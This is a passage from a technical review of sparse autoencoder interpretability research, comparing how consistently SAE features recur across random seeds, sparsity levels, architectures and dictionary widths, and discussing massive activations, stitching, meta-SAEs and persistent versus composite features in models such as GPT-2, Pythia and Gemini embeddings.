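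| The loss is within a constant factor of the best possible | No, because the best possible loss is unknown |
| Atoms occur in varied combinations and strengths | No. Only the learned features are visible |
| A fixed list of atoms exists, with $K$ active at a time | Not directly |

Nelson and colleagues' condition on pooled features comes closest to a practical test of a dictionary. They score how far a set of features is from being perpendicular, with zero meaning exactly perpendicular. On Pythia-160M, the score was 0.183 for the TopK SAE and 0.114 for one they had trained to keep the score low. But the score is an average, while the theorem depends on the worst case. To save computation, they also use the $2k$ strongest features on a single input instead of features from random pairs of inputs, because the strongest features are likely to overlap most.

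Checks on learned features can't establish that the atoms meet the same conditions. If an SAE has merged two atoms that always occur together, its features may still look varied and well separated, which hides the violation. The existence of atoms can only be tested indirectly, through predictions such as Peng and colleagues' claims about matches across widths and training data. The assumption that they exist could also be false in a way that none of these checks would detect, for example if some concepts lie along a curve instead of a single direction.

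The number of active atoms, $K$, matters most in practice because researchers choose $k$. Song and colleagues found in simulations that both recovery and agreement between runs fall when $k$ is too small or too large, so they suggest choosing the $k$ at which separate runs agree best. Peng and colleagues point to rising cosines between related features as a sign that $k$ is too small, because those features then share part of their direction. Neither method identifies $K$, and a single $K$ may not exist, since a token in a dense legal citation probably involves more concepts than a comma.

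## Retraining with a different random seed

In a real model nobody can observe the atoms, but researchers can train a second dictionary and compare it with the first. In the cleanest comparison, they keep the model, text and settings fixed and change only the random seed, which sets the SAE's initial weights. If the activations and the loss determined a unique dictionary and training reliably found it, both runs would learn the same features in a different order. In practice, some features recur in almost every run, while others almost never do.

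### How many features recur

Paulo and Belrose used 8 billion tokens of text to train two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on the output of the sixth layer's MLP in Pythia-160M (the MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token separately). Only 42% of the features passed their strict test, which compares both encoder rows and decoder directions. The 30% for Llama 3 8B came from a wider dictionary of about 131,000 features. An earlier blog post from their research group, EleutherAI, reports 53% for two SAEs with the same width, layer and amount of text as the Pythia pair. The cause of the gap is unclear, so ten-point differences between studies may not mean much.

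Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. On average, about 35% of the features in one dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of recurring in each other dictionary, only about 1% would recur in none of the eight ($0.58^8 \approx 0.013$). So features must differ widely in how likely they are to recur.

Gerasimov and colleagues estimated this likelihood, the reappearance probability, for each feature in their 96 SAEs. Each was a TopK SAE with 16,384 features and $k = 64$, trained on a billion tokens from layer 7 of GPT-2. They counted a feature as stable if it had a match in at least 95% of the other SAEs (91 of 95), and unstable if it had a match in at most 5% (4 of 95). By these definitions, 52% of the features were stable and 10% were unstable. The other 38% fell in between, with relatively few near the middle.

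The average reappearance probability was about 0.75, so two of these SAEs would typically share about 75% of their features. "75% of features are shared" and "52% of features are stable" are therefore both accurate descriptions of the same dictionaries.

Stability is a weaker criterion when it is tested with fewer runs. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim and colleagues trained only three SAEs per setting on Pythia-70M, so a feature needs two matches to count as stable. A feature with a true reappearance probability of 0.7 has a 49% chance of passing that test, but practically no chance of matching in 91 of 95 runs. Their finding that 64% of features are stable at $k = 64$ is therefore not evidence that Pythia-70M has more stable features than GPT-2.

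Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply, although automatically written explanations could still score well. So the text and the loss alone do not make features recur. The trained model's activations must have some structure that leads separate runs to the same features, but this doesn't establish that each recurring feature is a model concept.

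### Width, sparsity, training time and data order

The effect of dictionary width on feature stability seems to vary. Paulo and Belrose found that two runs shared fewer features when the dictionary was wider. When Gerasimov and colleagues widened their dictionaries from 16,384 to 65,536 features, the share of unstable features rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M but fell from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2.

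The effect of sparsity is more consistent. For TopK SAEs on GPT-2, the stable share fell from 62% at $k = 32$ to 50% at $k = 80$. On Pythia-70M, Lim and colleagues found 64% at $k = 64$, 56% at $k = 128$ and 3.4% at $k = 256$. Pythia-70M's activations have 512 dimensions, so $k = 256$ is the largest value at which the spark condition could hold.

Dead features explain part of the collapse, because 69% of the dictionary never fired at $k = 256$. But even among the features that fired regularly, only about 16% were stable. Lim and colleagues also replaced the threshold of 0.7 with one based on the similarity of random features. This raised the share of features that matched at $k = 256$ to at most 15%, compared with at least 66% at the smaller values of $k$.

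A smaller $k$ does not always improve agreement between runs. Song and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with six values of $k$ from 20 to 640. Agreement was highest at $k = 20$ on Pythia-160M, but at $k = 80$ on Gemma 2 2B. This fits their simulations, in which agreement fell when $k$ was above or below the true number of active atoms.

As Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training text from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell early on and then levelled off at about 8%. The stable share kept rising, but more and more slowly.

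Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues each fed the data to all their SAEs in the same order. Lim and colleagues note that this probably makes the dictionaries easier to match. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the order along with the initial weights in some experiments on GPT-2 and fixed it in others. Two runs shared 46.6% of their features when the order differed and 45.8% when it was the same, so the order made almost no difference. But these SAEs were trained on only 5 million activations, each used about 16 times. The order could matter more in a single pass over billions of tokens.

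### Which features recur

Features that fire often are more likely to recur. Song and colleagues matched two TopK dictionaries for Pythia-160M and grouped the pairs by how often they fired. The mean cosine similarity rose from 0.51 in the rarest group to 0.96 in the most frequent, although both groups were small. In GPT-2, stable features fired on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. But Paulo and Belrose found many features that occurred in only one of nine dictionaries and yet fired more often than features that occurred in all nine.

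Stable and unstable features also respond to different properties of text. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model write a short explanation of each feature based on examples of text that activate it. Explanations of unstable features tended to describe spelling, such as words that begin with "Tor" or contain "cran". Explanations of stable features more often described how words are used, as in "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of explanations for unstable features and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. Given only the explanations, GPT-5 correctly sorted 88 of 100 features into the two groups.

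This is a difference in averages, and some features that don't recur are still easy to explain, like the one for country names in Supreme Court citations. Another was active on definite articles and other words typical of legal and formal text, while its assigned partner in the other dictionary was active on punctuation and connecting words. Paulo and Belrose picked such examples because they scored high in one dictionary and low in the other, so the examples don't show how common such features are.

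To find out how much stable and unstable features matter, Gerasimov and colleagues deleted random sets of each from the SAE's reconstruction. They measured how much of the activations' variance the reconstruction still explained, and how well GPT-2 predicted the next token when the reconstruction replaced the activation. They deleted four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features fire less often. Deleting the stable features still worsened both measures far more.

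The four-to-one ratio more than offsets the difference in frequency, a factor of about 2.4. It doesn't fully control for activation strength, since the strongest activations belong mostly to stable features. Because the test uses random sets, it shows only that unstable features matter less as a group, and a few individual ones could still matter a great deal.

### Different features, similar subspace

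Two runs might fail to find the same features because they divide the same region of activation space differently. Suppose a model represents something in a plane. One SAE might cover the plane with features at 0 and 90 degrees and another with features at 45 and 135 degrees. The cosine similarity between a feature from one SAE and a feature from the other would be at most 0.707, so none would match at a threshold above that, even though both pairs span the same plane.

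Gerasimov and colleagues looked for this in GPT-2. They computed the effective rank of each group of features, which is roughly the number of dimensions its directions substantially use. In groups of equal size, unstable features used 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions, while stable ones used about 80%. The subspace that best fitted the unstable features of one run also fitted those of other runs well.

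"Lower-rank" is relative here, since 59% of 768 is still about 450 dimensions. A random subspace of that size would capture 59% of the squared length of any direction on average, so a good fit between runs is partly due to chance. In a more convincing test, Gerasimov and colleagues trained a linear classifier to identify one run's unstable features from their directions alone, and it worked almost equally well on other runs. Unstable features therefore tend to lie in a particular region of the space, even though their individual directions change between runs.

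A simulation with 100 atoms in 32 dimensions shows how this can happen. Eighty of the atoms had generic directions and 20 lay in a single plane, and each activation was the sum of eight atoms. Features for the generic atoms recurred in nearly every run, while features for the atoms in the plane had a reappearance probability of about 0.25. The identifiability theorems would suggest this result, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark condition fails for these atoms as soon as two may be active at once.

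But rotation within the plane cannot be the whole explanation. If each run had placed just four features in the plane, spaced 90 degrees apart, no direction in it would have been more than 45 degrees from the nearest feature, so every feature in the plane would have had a match at a threshold of 0.7. A rate of 0.25 suggests that many learned features pointed partly out of the plane, or that they clustered and left some of it uncovered. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that all unstable features in real models arise as they do in the simulation.

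They also built a better dictionary from the recurring features. They pooled the features of several SAEs, dropped any feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to one already in the pool, and kept the 16,384 with the highest reappearance probabilities. They then trained the new SAE briefly, on about 2 million tokens. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. An SAE built from the features least likely to reappear did worse than one trained from random weights for the same time.

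On a standard set of SAE tests, the pooled dictionary was slightly better than an ordinary one at detecting concepts with a single feature (0.673 against 0.656), and its features were slightly easier to explain (0.850 against 0.818). It did slightly worse on two tests of changing one concept without affecting others. So a dictionary can be made more stable without much loss of quality, though this requires training several SAEs first. But during the further training, some of the selected features drifted towards directions with a lower reappearance probability. Those directions must therefore help with reconstruction, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that unstable features are only noise.

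### Predicting recurrence from a single run

Training many SAEs is expensive, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict from a single run which features would recur. They gave a simple classifier six statistics for each feature:

- how often it fires
- how strongly it fires when active
- how much the reconstruction error rises without it
- the length of its encoder row
- its encoder bias
- its "neighbor crowding", the mean cosine between its direction and the ten closest directions in the same dictionary

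At $k = 64$, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.869. This is the probability that it ranks a random stable feature above a random unstable one, so 0.5 would be chance. Firing frequency alone reached only 0.610. Lim and colleagues left out all features that matched in only one of the other two dictionaries, which made the task somewhat easier.

The classifier also worked on other models. Trained on Pythia-70M, it scored 0.819 on Pythia-410M, compared with 0.831 for a classifier trained on Pythia-410M's own features. On GPT-2 small it scored 0.772, compared with 0.823 for a classifier trained on that model's features, but only after Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics to GPT-2's ranges. Without rescaling it scored 0.414, worse than chance. The classifier transferred poorly from early to late in training. When trained on features from SAEs at 50 million training tokens, it scored only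 0.697 on SAEs at a billion.

Crowding was the best single predictor of recurrence, with an AUROC of 0.816. Features in crowded regions recurred more often, which surprised Lim and colleagues. They had expected isolated features to recur most, because a crowded region seems to leave more freedom in where to put each direction.

One possible, trivial reason is that a feature in a crowded region could pass the threshold by matching a neighbor of its true counterpart. Lim and colleagues tested this by comparing when features fire. Stable features and their matches fired on largely the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the correlation with the second-best match was at most 0.03. Agreement was higher in the most crowded tenth of features (0.95) than in the most isolated tenth (0.87). The matches in crowded regions are therefore genuine, at least in the sense that both features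 respond to the same inputs. Li's removal experiments on image models address whether matched features also have the same effect on the model.

The crowding result is compatible with the results on subspaces, even though features that use fewer dimensions might be expected to be more crowded. A group of features can avoid part of the space and still span several hundred dimensions, which leaves plenty of room for a feature to be far from its ten nearest neighbors. Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions contain concepts so important that every run learns many features for them. That is plausible, but they have not tested it.

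### Is TopK more or less stable than L1?

Song and colleagues report a PW-MCC of 0.82 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M and 0.79 on Gemma 2 2B. Standard SAEs with an L1 penalty scored only 0.47 and 0.57. Paulo and Belrose found the reverse on GPT-2, where SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more features between runs than TopK SAEs did. The comparisons differ in several ways:

| Study | Model | Width | Measure | TopK | Standard L1 |
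|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | GPT-2 | Not comparable | Share with both cosines at least 0.7 | Lower | Higher |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 16,384 | Mean cosine over all features | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Share with a match in at least 91 of 95 runs | 52% | 81% |
| Delisle and Tan | GPT-2 | 3,072 | Share of active features with a match | 46% | 75% |

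The high score for TopK is compatible with the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found on the same model. PW-MCC is a mean cosine, whereas the 42% is a share of features. In one pair of Song and colleagues' dictionaries, 83% of the matched pairs had a cosine of at least 0.58, so at most 83% can have reached 0.7. Paulo and Belrose also require the encoder rows to agree, which lowers their figure further. Their dictionaries were twice as wide and came from a different part of the layer, and Song and colleagues reported the value of $k$ that gave the best agreement. The amount of training does not help to explain the gap, because Paulo and Belrose trained on 8 billion tokens and Song and colleagues on 500 million, which should have raised Paulo and Belrose's figure.

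The reversed order of the two architectures, which these differences don't explain, is most likely due to dead features. A dead feature in one run has no real counterpart in another, but PW-MCC still includes it in the mean. In a hypothetical dictionary whose dead half had a mean cosine of 0.1 and whose live half had a mean of 0.85, the PW-MCC would be 0.475. Song and colleagues found many dead or rarely active features in their standard SAEs and say that these pulled the score down. On Pythia-160M, their best standard SAE also had the strongest L1 penalty they tried, so a stronger penalty might have given a higher score.

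The other two studies avoid most of this problem. Gerasimov and colleagues trained with an extra loss term that revives dead features, and only 0.3% of the features in their standard SAE were unstable. Delisle and Tan counted only features that fired on at least about 0.1% of tokens. They compared the architectures in eight language models, with about 60 active features per token in each case. Standard SAEs shared 71% to 84% of these features between runs, while TopK SAEs shared 46% to 67%.

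Delisle and Tan also tested the penalty directly by adding an L1 term to TopK SAEs for GPT-2. A moderate penalty raised the share of matching features from 46% to 57% and changed the reconstruction error and the number of active features by less than 1%. On Pythia-1.4B, a stronger penalty raised the share from 63% to 79% and increased the reconstruction error by about 3%.

Paulo and Belrose therefore seem to be right that active features agree more between runs under an L1 penalty. But the penalty also makes the SAE less accurate. At nearly the same sparsity, the standard SAE of Gerasimov and colleagues explained 83% of the variance, while their TopK SAE explained 89%. Features that agree more also aren't necessarily closer to model concepts, because the L1 penalty favours merged features in every run.

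### Massive activations

Delisle and Tan found that the most important features in several models were less stable than others, even if stable features matter more on average. They removed each feature from the SAE's reconstruction in turn and ranked the features by how much worse the model then predicted the next token. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features.

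The cause is massive activations: at a few tokens, often the first in a text, a few of the numbers in an activation become enormous. They help to create attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of the model's attention regardless of their content. Because these values are so large, a single direction, the first principal component (PC1), accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the ten models that Delisle and Tan studied.

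A TopK SAE can reconstruct PC1 in infinitely many ways. Let $v$ be the direction of PC1 and $u$ any direction perpendicular to it. To reconstruct an activation $a v$, the SAE can use one feature along $v$ with strength $a$, or the two features

$$d_{\pm} = \cos\theta\, v \pm \sin\theta\, u$$

with a strength of $a/(2\cos\theta)$ each. The parts along $u$ cancel, and the reconstruction is exact in both cases. Another run may choose a different $u$. If it is perpendicular to the first and $\theta$ is 80 degrees, the cosine between the features of the two runs is only $\cos^2\theta = 0.03$.

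The same arithmetic explains why these features look so important. Removing both leaves a squared error of $a^2$. Removing only one leaves an error of $a^2/(4\cos^2\theta)$, which is $8.3a^2$ at 80 degrees, because nothing cancels the remaining feature's sideways part. When Delisle and Tan removed only the sideways parts of the top 50 features, they reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage in four models.

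An L1 penalty discourages this arrangement because the two features have a total strength of $a/\cos\theta$, which is 5.8 times that of a single feature along $v$ when $\theta$ is 80 degrees. In GPT-2, 6% of the top 50 features recurred without the penalty and 95% recurred with the moderate penalty.

Two remedies are simpler. The first is to remove PC1 from the activations before training and add it back to the reconstruction, which raised the share for GPT-2 from 5.5% to 73%. The second, which needs no retraining, is to leave out every feature whose squared cosine with PC1 is at least 0.01. Of the new top 50 features, 77.5% recurred.

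The size of the problem depends on the model and on how researchers measure importance. In two Gemma 2 models, where PC1 is less dominant, about 90% of the top 50 features recurred without correction. In GPT-2, 83% of the top 50 recurred when Delisle and Tan replaced a feature's positive values with other values from its usual range instead of setting them to zero. In Pythia-1.4B, the same change raised the share to only 27.5%.

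Massive activations don't explain why so many other features fail to recur. The features that jointly reconstruct PC1 make up only about 1% of active features. Removing PC1 before training changed the share of all features that recurred only slightly in GPT-2, from 47% to 44%, but raised it from 48% to 61% in Qwen 2.5 7B, where PC1 is most dominant. Across all features, importance correlated weakly with recurrence (0.11 to 0.19), in line with the deletion test of Gerasimov and colleagues. The exceptions are concentrated among the most important features, where researchers usually look for features that explain a model's behaviour.

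## Wider dictionaries: features that split, merge, persist or appear

Retraining with a new seed keeps the width fixed, but the width is also an arbitrary choice. If features are units of the model, a wider dictionary should keep the features of a narrower one and add those it lacked. The first comparison of widths, by Bricken and colleagues, gave a less tidy result. They trained dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 features on the same small language model. The narrowest had one feature for base64, the middle one had three, and the widest had many more.

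Together, the three features in the middle dictionary covered the text that activated the single broad one. One fired mostly on letters, one mostly on digits, and the third on base64 strings that encode ordinary text. The split between letters and digits matters for predicting the next token because the model's tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into one token, so a digit token is never followed by another digit. The digit feature accordingly gave digits much less support as the next token. Similarly, a broad feature for "the" in mathematical prose promoted words such as "denominator" and "theorem", while a narrower one for "the" in text about machine learning promoted "dataset" and "classifier".

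Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited width would return an idealised set of "true features". Many of these would lie in tight clusters with similar directions, and a narrow dictionary would cover each cluster with a single broader feature. On this view splitting is harmless, because a narrow dictionary summarises a wide one and the splitting eventually ends. But they also noticed that features at one width could both split and merge to form the features at the next, so the refinement was not a simple tree.

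### Stitching dictionaries together

A wider SAE might reconstruct activations better because it contains concepts that the narrower one lacks. Or it might represent the same information with fewer active features. Leask and colleagues separated these possibilities by moving features from one SAE to another, a method they call stitching. They used eight SAEs with an L1 penalty, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304. For each pair of SAEs, the method works as follows:

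1. Take a feature from the wider SAE and add its contribution to the narrower SAE's reconstruction.
2. Measure the reconstruction error. If it falls, the feature carries new information. If it rises, the narrower SAE already represented that information, and the reconstruction now contains it twice.
3. Add all the features that carry new information.
4. Swap the remaining features in groups. Draw a line between a wide and a narrow feature if their cosine exceeds a threshold. Features connected by a chain of lines form a group, and the wide members of each group replace the narrow ones.

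Testing every combination of features would take too long, so the threshold also decides which features count as new. Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier account of the work, give the counts behind the threshold of 0.7. They added each feature of the 1,536-feature SAE to the 768-feature SAE by itself:

| Highest cosine with a feature in the narrower SAE | Error fell | Error rose |
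|---|---|---|
| At most 0.7 | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 | 281 | 598 |

They call the threshold somewhat arbitrary, but a simple calculation gives nearly the same value. Suppose a concept has direction $d$ and strength $z$, and the narrower SAE represents it only through its closest feature, which has a cosine of $c$ with $d$. The squared error is then $z^2(1-c^2)$. Adding the wider SAE's feature for the concept at full strength overshoots by the part already present, so the squared error becomes $z^2c^2$. The addition reduces the error only if $c^2 < 1/2$, which means a cosine below 0.707.

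For two SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, Leask and colleagues found that the effect switched from helping to hurting at about 0.4. The same calculation gives this value if the narrower SAE spreads a concept evenly over three perpendicular features, because $3 \times 0.41^2 \approx 1/2$. This is only a possible explanation, but it shows why one threshold may not suit every model.

The threshold also identifies new features more reliably than redundant ones. Of the features below it, 96% lowered the error, but almost a third of those above it did too, even though they resembled old features.

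One of the new features fires on "make sure". The closest feature in the 768-feature SAE, for words such as "suggest" and "note", had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.35. Adding all 657 new features to the narrower SAE lowered its error by almost 10%. The new features made up 43% of the wider dictionary, which is too many for differences between training runs to explain. Leask and colleagues found that only 6% of features lacked a match above 0.7 when two SAEs had the same width.

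Most swaps instead made the reconstruction slightly worse but reduced the number of active features. A wider dictionary therefore both adds missing information and represents old information more sparsely. None of the eight dictionaries was complete, since the last doubling of the width still reduced the error from 1.21 to 1.14.

### Why extra width leads to merging

Some wide features had a high cosine similarity with several narrow ones, which suggests that they merge narrow features instead of splitting them. In the coloured-shapes example, nine merged features with one active per object have a lower L1 penalty than six separate features with two active, so the penalty favours merging once the dictionary has room for the merged features.

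Merged features quickly fill a dictionary because each combination needs its own. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 separate features or 100 merged ones, and a third property with ten values raises this to 30 or 1,000. In an SAE with limited width, merging existing concepts therefore leaves less room to add missing ones.

The loss determines which is the better use of a feature. Suppose $\lambda = 0.1$, every concept has strength 1 and all their directions are perpendicular. A feature for a missing concept lowers the loss by

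$$(1 - \lambda/2)^2 \approx 0.90$$

on each input that contains the concept. A "blue square" feature, added to a dictionary that already has "blue" and "square", lowers it by

$$(2 - \sqrt{2})\lambda - \lambda^2/4 \approx 0.056$$

on each blue square. The merged feature is therefore worth more only if blue squares are at least 16 times as common as the missing concept. In text, some combinations of concepts are far more than 16 times as common as some rare concepts. A wide dictionary should then contain both merged features for common combinations and new features for rare concepts, which is roughly the mixture that stitching found.

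Merging and splitting may stop once a dictionary is wide enough. With unlimited width, an L1 penalty favours a separate feature for every direction in the data, but the data may contain few directions. When Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 features on points arranged in a cross, only four became active, one for each arm. He shows more generally that an extra feature can't lower the loss once the SAE reconstructs every activation to within a distance of $\lambda/2$, so a stronger penalty stops merging and splitting earlier.

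*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports this pattern in small networks that had learned to tell whether certain bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The networks had 64 hidden neurons, and the dictionaries ranged from half to 16 times that width. As the dictionaries grew, the number of features levelled off if the L1 penalty was strong enough, but kept growing under the weakest penalty. However, the task involved only a handful of meaningful features, and nobody knows where the count would level off for a language model.

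### Taking "Einstein" apart

To test whether wide dictionaries contain merged features, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. It rebuilt each direction from, on average, four of its 2,304 "meta-features".

The feature for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-features for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The feature for the Android operating system decomposed into meta-features for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Leask and colleagues then gave a language model the explanations of the meta-features active for one feature and asked it to pick that feature out of five. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

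The meta-features also resembled features in an ordinary SAE of similar width. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-feature's direction with the closest direction from such an SAE and retrained just the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. Features in a wide dictionary are therefore approximately sums of features that a narrow dictionary learns directly from the activations.

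The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, far more than the roughly 5% that, by a rough calculation, the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain. But 45% is unexplained, so the part that the meta-features miss is, on average, about two thirds as long as the original direction. The meta-features for "scientist", "German" and "famous person" would fit Max Planck as well as Einstein, and the missing part may distinguish the two.

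The result also depends on how researchers train the first SAE. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applied meta-SAEs to two types of dictionary. At the largest width, the meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance for BatchTopK SAEs and 42% for Matryoshka SAEs, which have to reconstruct activations with the first part of the dictionary alone. The figure rose with width for BatchTopK and stayed roughly constant for Matryoshka. Since the training method changes how far meta-SAEs can decompose the features, some of the structure the features share must come from the SAE rather than the network.

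### Features that persist

Stitching is used to find new features in a wider dictionary, whereas Peng and colleagues looked for features of a narrower dictionary that remain in wider ones. They trained TopK SAEs of nine widths, from 512 to 131,072, on the Gemini and Nemotron embedding models. They call a feature persistent if one-to-one matching pairs it with a feature in every wider dictionary, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

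At a width of 4,096, about 70% of directions persisted in both models. When Peng and colleagues correlated activations instead, 60% persisted for Gemini and 66% for Nemotron. We would expect this from the recovery principle if the persistent features correspond to common atoms. In dictionaries of 16,384 to 65,536 features, how often a feature fired also predicted well whether it persisted, with AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.92.

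A shared random seed could inflate such figures, as it did for the archetypal SAEs. Peng and colleagues say they fixed the seed separately for each run, but different widths could still have used the same one. They also retrained three of the Gemini dictionaries with another seed. At 4,096 features, 72.7% of the new dictionary's directions were persistent, compared with 72.6% of the original's, so a shared seed can't explain the persistence.

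These extra runs also make it possible to compare the effect of changing the width with that of simply retraining:

| Width of the Gemini dictionary | Match in a second run of the same width | Match in every wider dictionary | Number of wider dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 8 |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 5 |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 2 |

At 512 features, nearly all features recur after retraining at the same width, but about a third of those matches disappear in wider dictionaries. At 32,768, almost half of the features fail to recur even at the same width, and also requiring matches in both wider dictionaries raises that share by only six percentage points. Widening therefore accounts for most of the lost matches in narrow dictionaries, and retraining for most of them in wide ones. The comparison slightly exaggerates this trend, because features at 512 must have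 matches in eight wider dictionaries and features at 32,768 in only two.

The number of persistent features still grows with width, from 303 to 2,974 to 15,881, even though their share of the dictionary falls at the largest width. The number of features that don't persist also grows.

Peng and colleagues contrast this with K-means, which divides texts into a chosen number of clusters by assigning each to the nearest cluster centre. As they increased the number of clusters from 512 to 131,072, the clusters got smaller. As the SAEs widened, they kept a similar number of features that fire often and added more and more that fire rarely.

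The contrast between K-means and SAEs comes partly from how the methods work. K-means assigns each text to exactly one cluster, so doubling the number of clusters halves their average size. It can't put the same text in both a "food" cluster and a "hash browns" cluster, whereas an SAE can activate both features on that text. The comparison shows that wider SAEs do more than divide the data into smaller pieces, but it doesn't show that the broad features are indivisible.

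### Molecules

Peng and colleagues propose that many of the features that don't persist are "molecules", mixtures of several atoms that separate when the dictionary is large enough. Their example has three perpendicular atoms, for pets, cats and dogs. Each text is about a cat or a dog, and the pet atom is active in both cases.

- With one feature for this family, the best direction is a mixture of two parts pet, one part cat and one part dog. It fires on both animals but can't tell them apart.
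- With two features, the best directions are "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog". They reconstruct every text exactly, but no feature fires on both animals.
- With three features, the SAE can learn pet, cat and dog separately.

The last step also requires a large enough $k$, because after it a text about a cat activates two features instead of one. An SAE with too few active features will keep the mixtures however wide it is. Under the model, if $k$ is large enough, broad features lost at medium widths should return at larger ones.

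A real example is a feature in the 4,096-feature Gemini dictionary that fires on texts about mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. Peng and colleagues rebuilt its direction from 17 features of the widest dictionary, and the result had a cosine similarity of 0.975 with the original. Those 17 features account for 95% of the direction's squared length. By a rough calculation, the best 17 from a set of random directions as large as the widest dictionary would account for only about a tenth. A feature for the word "transform" contributed most, and separate features for the films, the electrical device and the general idea of change contributed less.

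Features for word beginnings follow the same sequence. At a width of 512, one feature was almost entirely the direction for words starting with "a", with small amounts of "as" and "ab". At 2,048, the feature for "ab" combined 0.85 times the "ab" direction with 0.36 times the "a" direction. At 131,072, the two were separate, but this is true by definition because Peng and colleagues used the widest dictionary's features as stand-ins for atoms. A still wider dictionary might split those features too.

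A better test is whether the directions of related features become less similar, since those for "ab" and "ap" should be similar only as long as both include some of the "a" direction. The median cosine between the directions for such prefixes fell from 0.144 at a width of 32,768 to 0.008 at 131,072. This supports the model, but $k$ also doubled from 64 to 128, so either change could have caused the drop.

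The pet example also reveals a weakness in the persistence test. The one-feature mixture has a cosine of 0.87 with "pet plus cat" and 0.82 with the pet atom. It would therefore have a match at every stage, even though no feature at the middle stage fires on all pets. More generally, if the family has $n$ equally common animals, the cosine between the broad mixture and each of its narrower replacements is

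$$\sqrt{\frac{n+1}{2n}}$$

which never falls below 0.707. In this example, comparing directions at a threshold of 0.7 can't detect splitting at all.

Correlating activations is a stricter test. If a broad feature is rare and fires with constant strength, and its replacement fires on a share $s$ of the same texts, their correlation is about $\sqrt{s}$. To pass at 0.7, the replacement has to fire on about half of the original texts. A feature that splits evenly into three fails, because its correlation with each part is 0.58. The shares of 60% and 66% are therefore better evidence of persistence than the higher figures for directions, but they can still include features that have lost almost half of their texts.

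### How far the two studies conflict

Most of the measurements in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* are compatible with those from stitching, although the paper presents its results as contrary to the conventional wisdom that features are unstable and keep splitting. The 2,974 persistent Gemini features make up 73% of the narrower dictionary but only about 2% of the widest. So most features in a narrow dictionary can have a match in a wide one even though nearly all the features in the wide one are new.

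Persistence also doesn't imply that a feature is atomic. A "blue square" feature could pass the test by recurring at every width above the one where merging "blue" and "square" became worthwhile. Leask and colleagues argue that no width yields a set of features that is unique, complete and atomic. The persistence results don't contradict this, since over a quarter of the features at width 4,096 and over half at width 32,768 had no match in at least one wider dictionary.

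Leask and colleagues think larger SAEs alone are unlikely to produce canonical units, and they advise choosing the width that suits the task. In their tests of how well single features detect known properties of text, such as the sentiment of a review, the best width varied with the dataset. Peng and colleagues, by contrast, expect larger SAEs to recover more and more atoms, provided that $k$ is appropriate.

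That condition may explain much of the difference. In the GPT-2 dictionaries, the average number of active features rose only from 35 to 44 as width increased 128-fold. In the Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries, $k$ rose from 32 to 128 as width increased 256-fold. The GPT-2 SAEs also had an L1 penalty, which favors merging features even when the dictionary is wide enough to keep them separate, whereas a TopK SAE gains nothing from using fewer than $k$ features.

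Peng and colleagues tested the effect of $k$ only by raising it in the narrower dictionary of each comparison. They retrained the 4,096-feature dictionaries with $k = 128$ instead of 32 and compared them with the same wider dictionaries, which had a $k$ of 64 or 128. Persistence fell from 72.6% to 58.7% for Gemini and from 69.4% to 63.6% for Nemotron. Most features still had a match in every wider dictionary, so persistence doesn't depend on $k$ rising with width. Keeping $k$ at 32 in the widest dictionaries would be more informative, and closer to the GPT-2 setting. If molecules form because too few features are allowed to be active, many of the persistent features should then disappear.

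The models also differ. An embedding model produces one vector for a whole text, and its features often stand for topics, such as jazz or trade tariffs. GPT-2 produces an activation for every token, which also carries information about spelling, grammar and the next word. Features might therefore persist less in GPT-2, and Peng and colleagues suggest testing the activations inside language models next. Until someone applies both methods to the same dictionaries, we can't conclude from the embedding results that the GPT-2 features would have stabilised with a larger number of active features.

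### Whether a feature with parts can be a unit

If a unit must be atomic, a feature that is only the sum of two others isn't a unit. The meta-SAE results don't show that most features are such sums, because the sums are only approximate and a feature that helps approximate another can itself be approximated by a sum that includes the other.

The coloured shapes illustrate the second problem. "Blue square" is the sum of "blue" and "square", apart from its length. But the sum of "blue circle", "blue square" and "blue triangle" has a cosine of 0.87 with "blue", so these three merged features explain 75% of the squared length of the "blue" direction. A meta-SAE with merged features in its dictionary could therefore make "blue" look like a compound, so explaining 55% of the variance doesn't establish which level is more basic.

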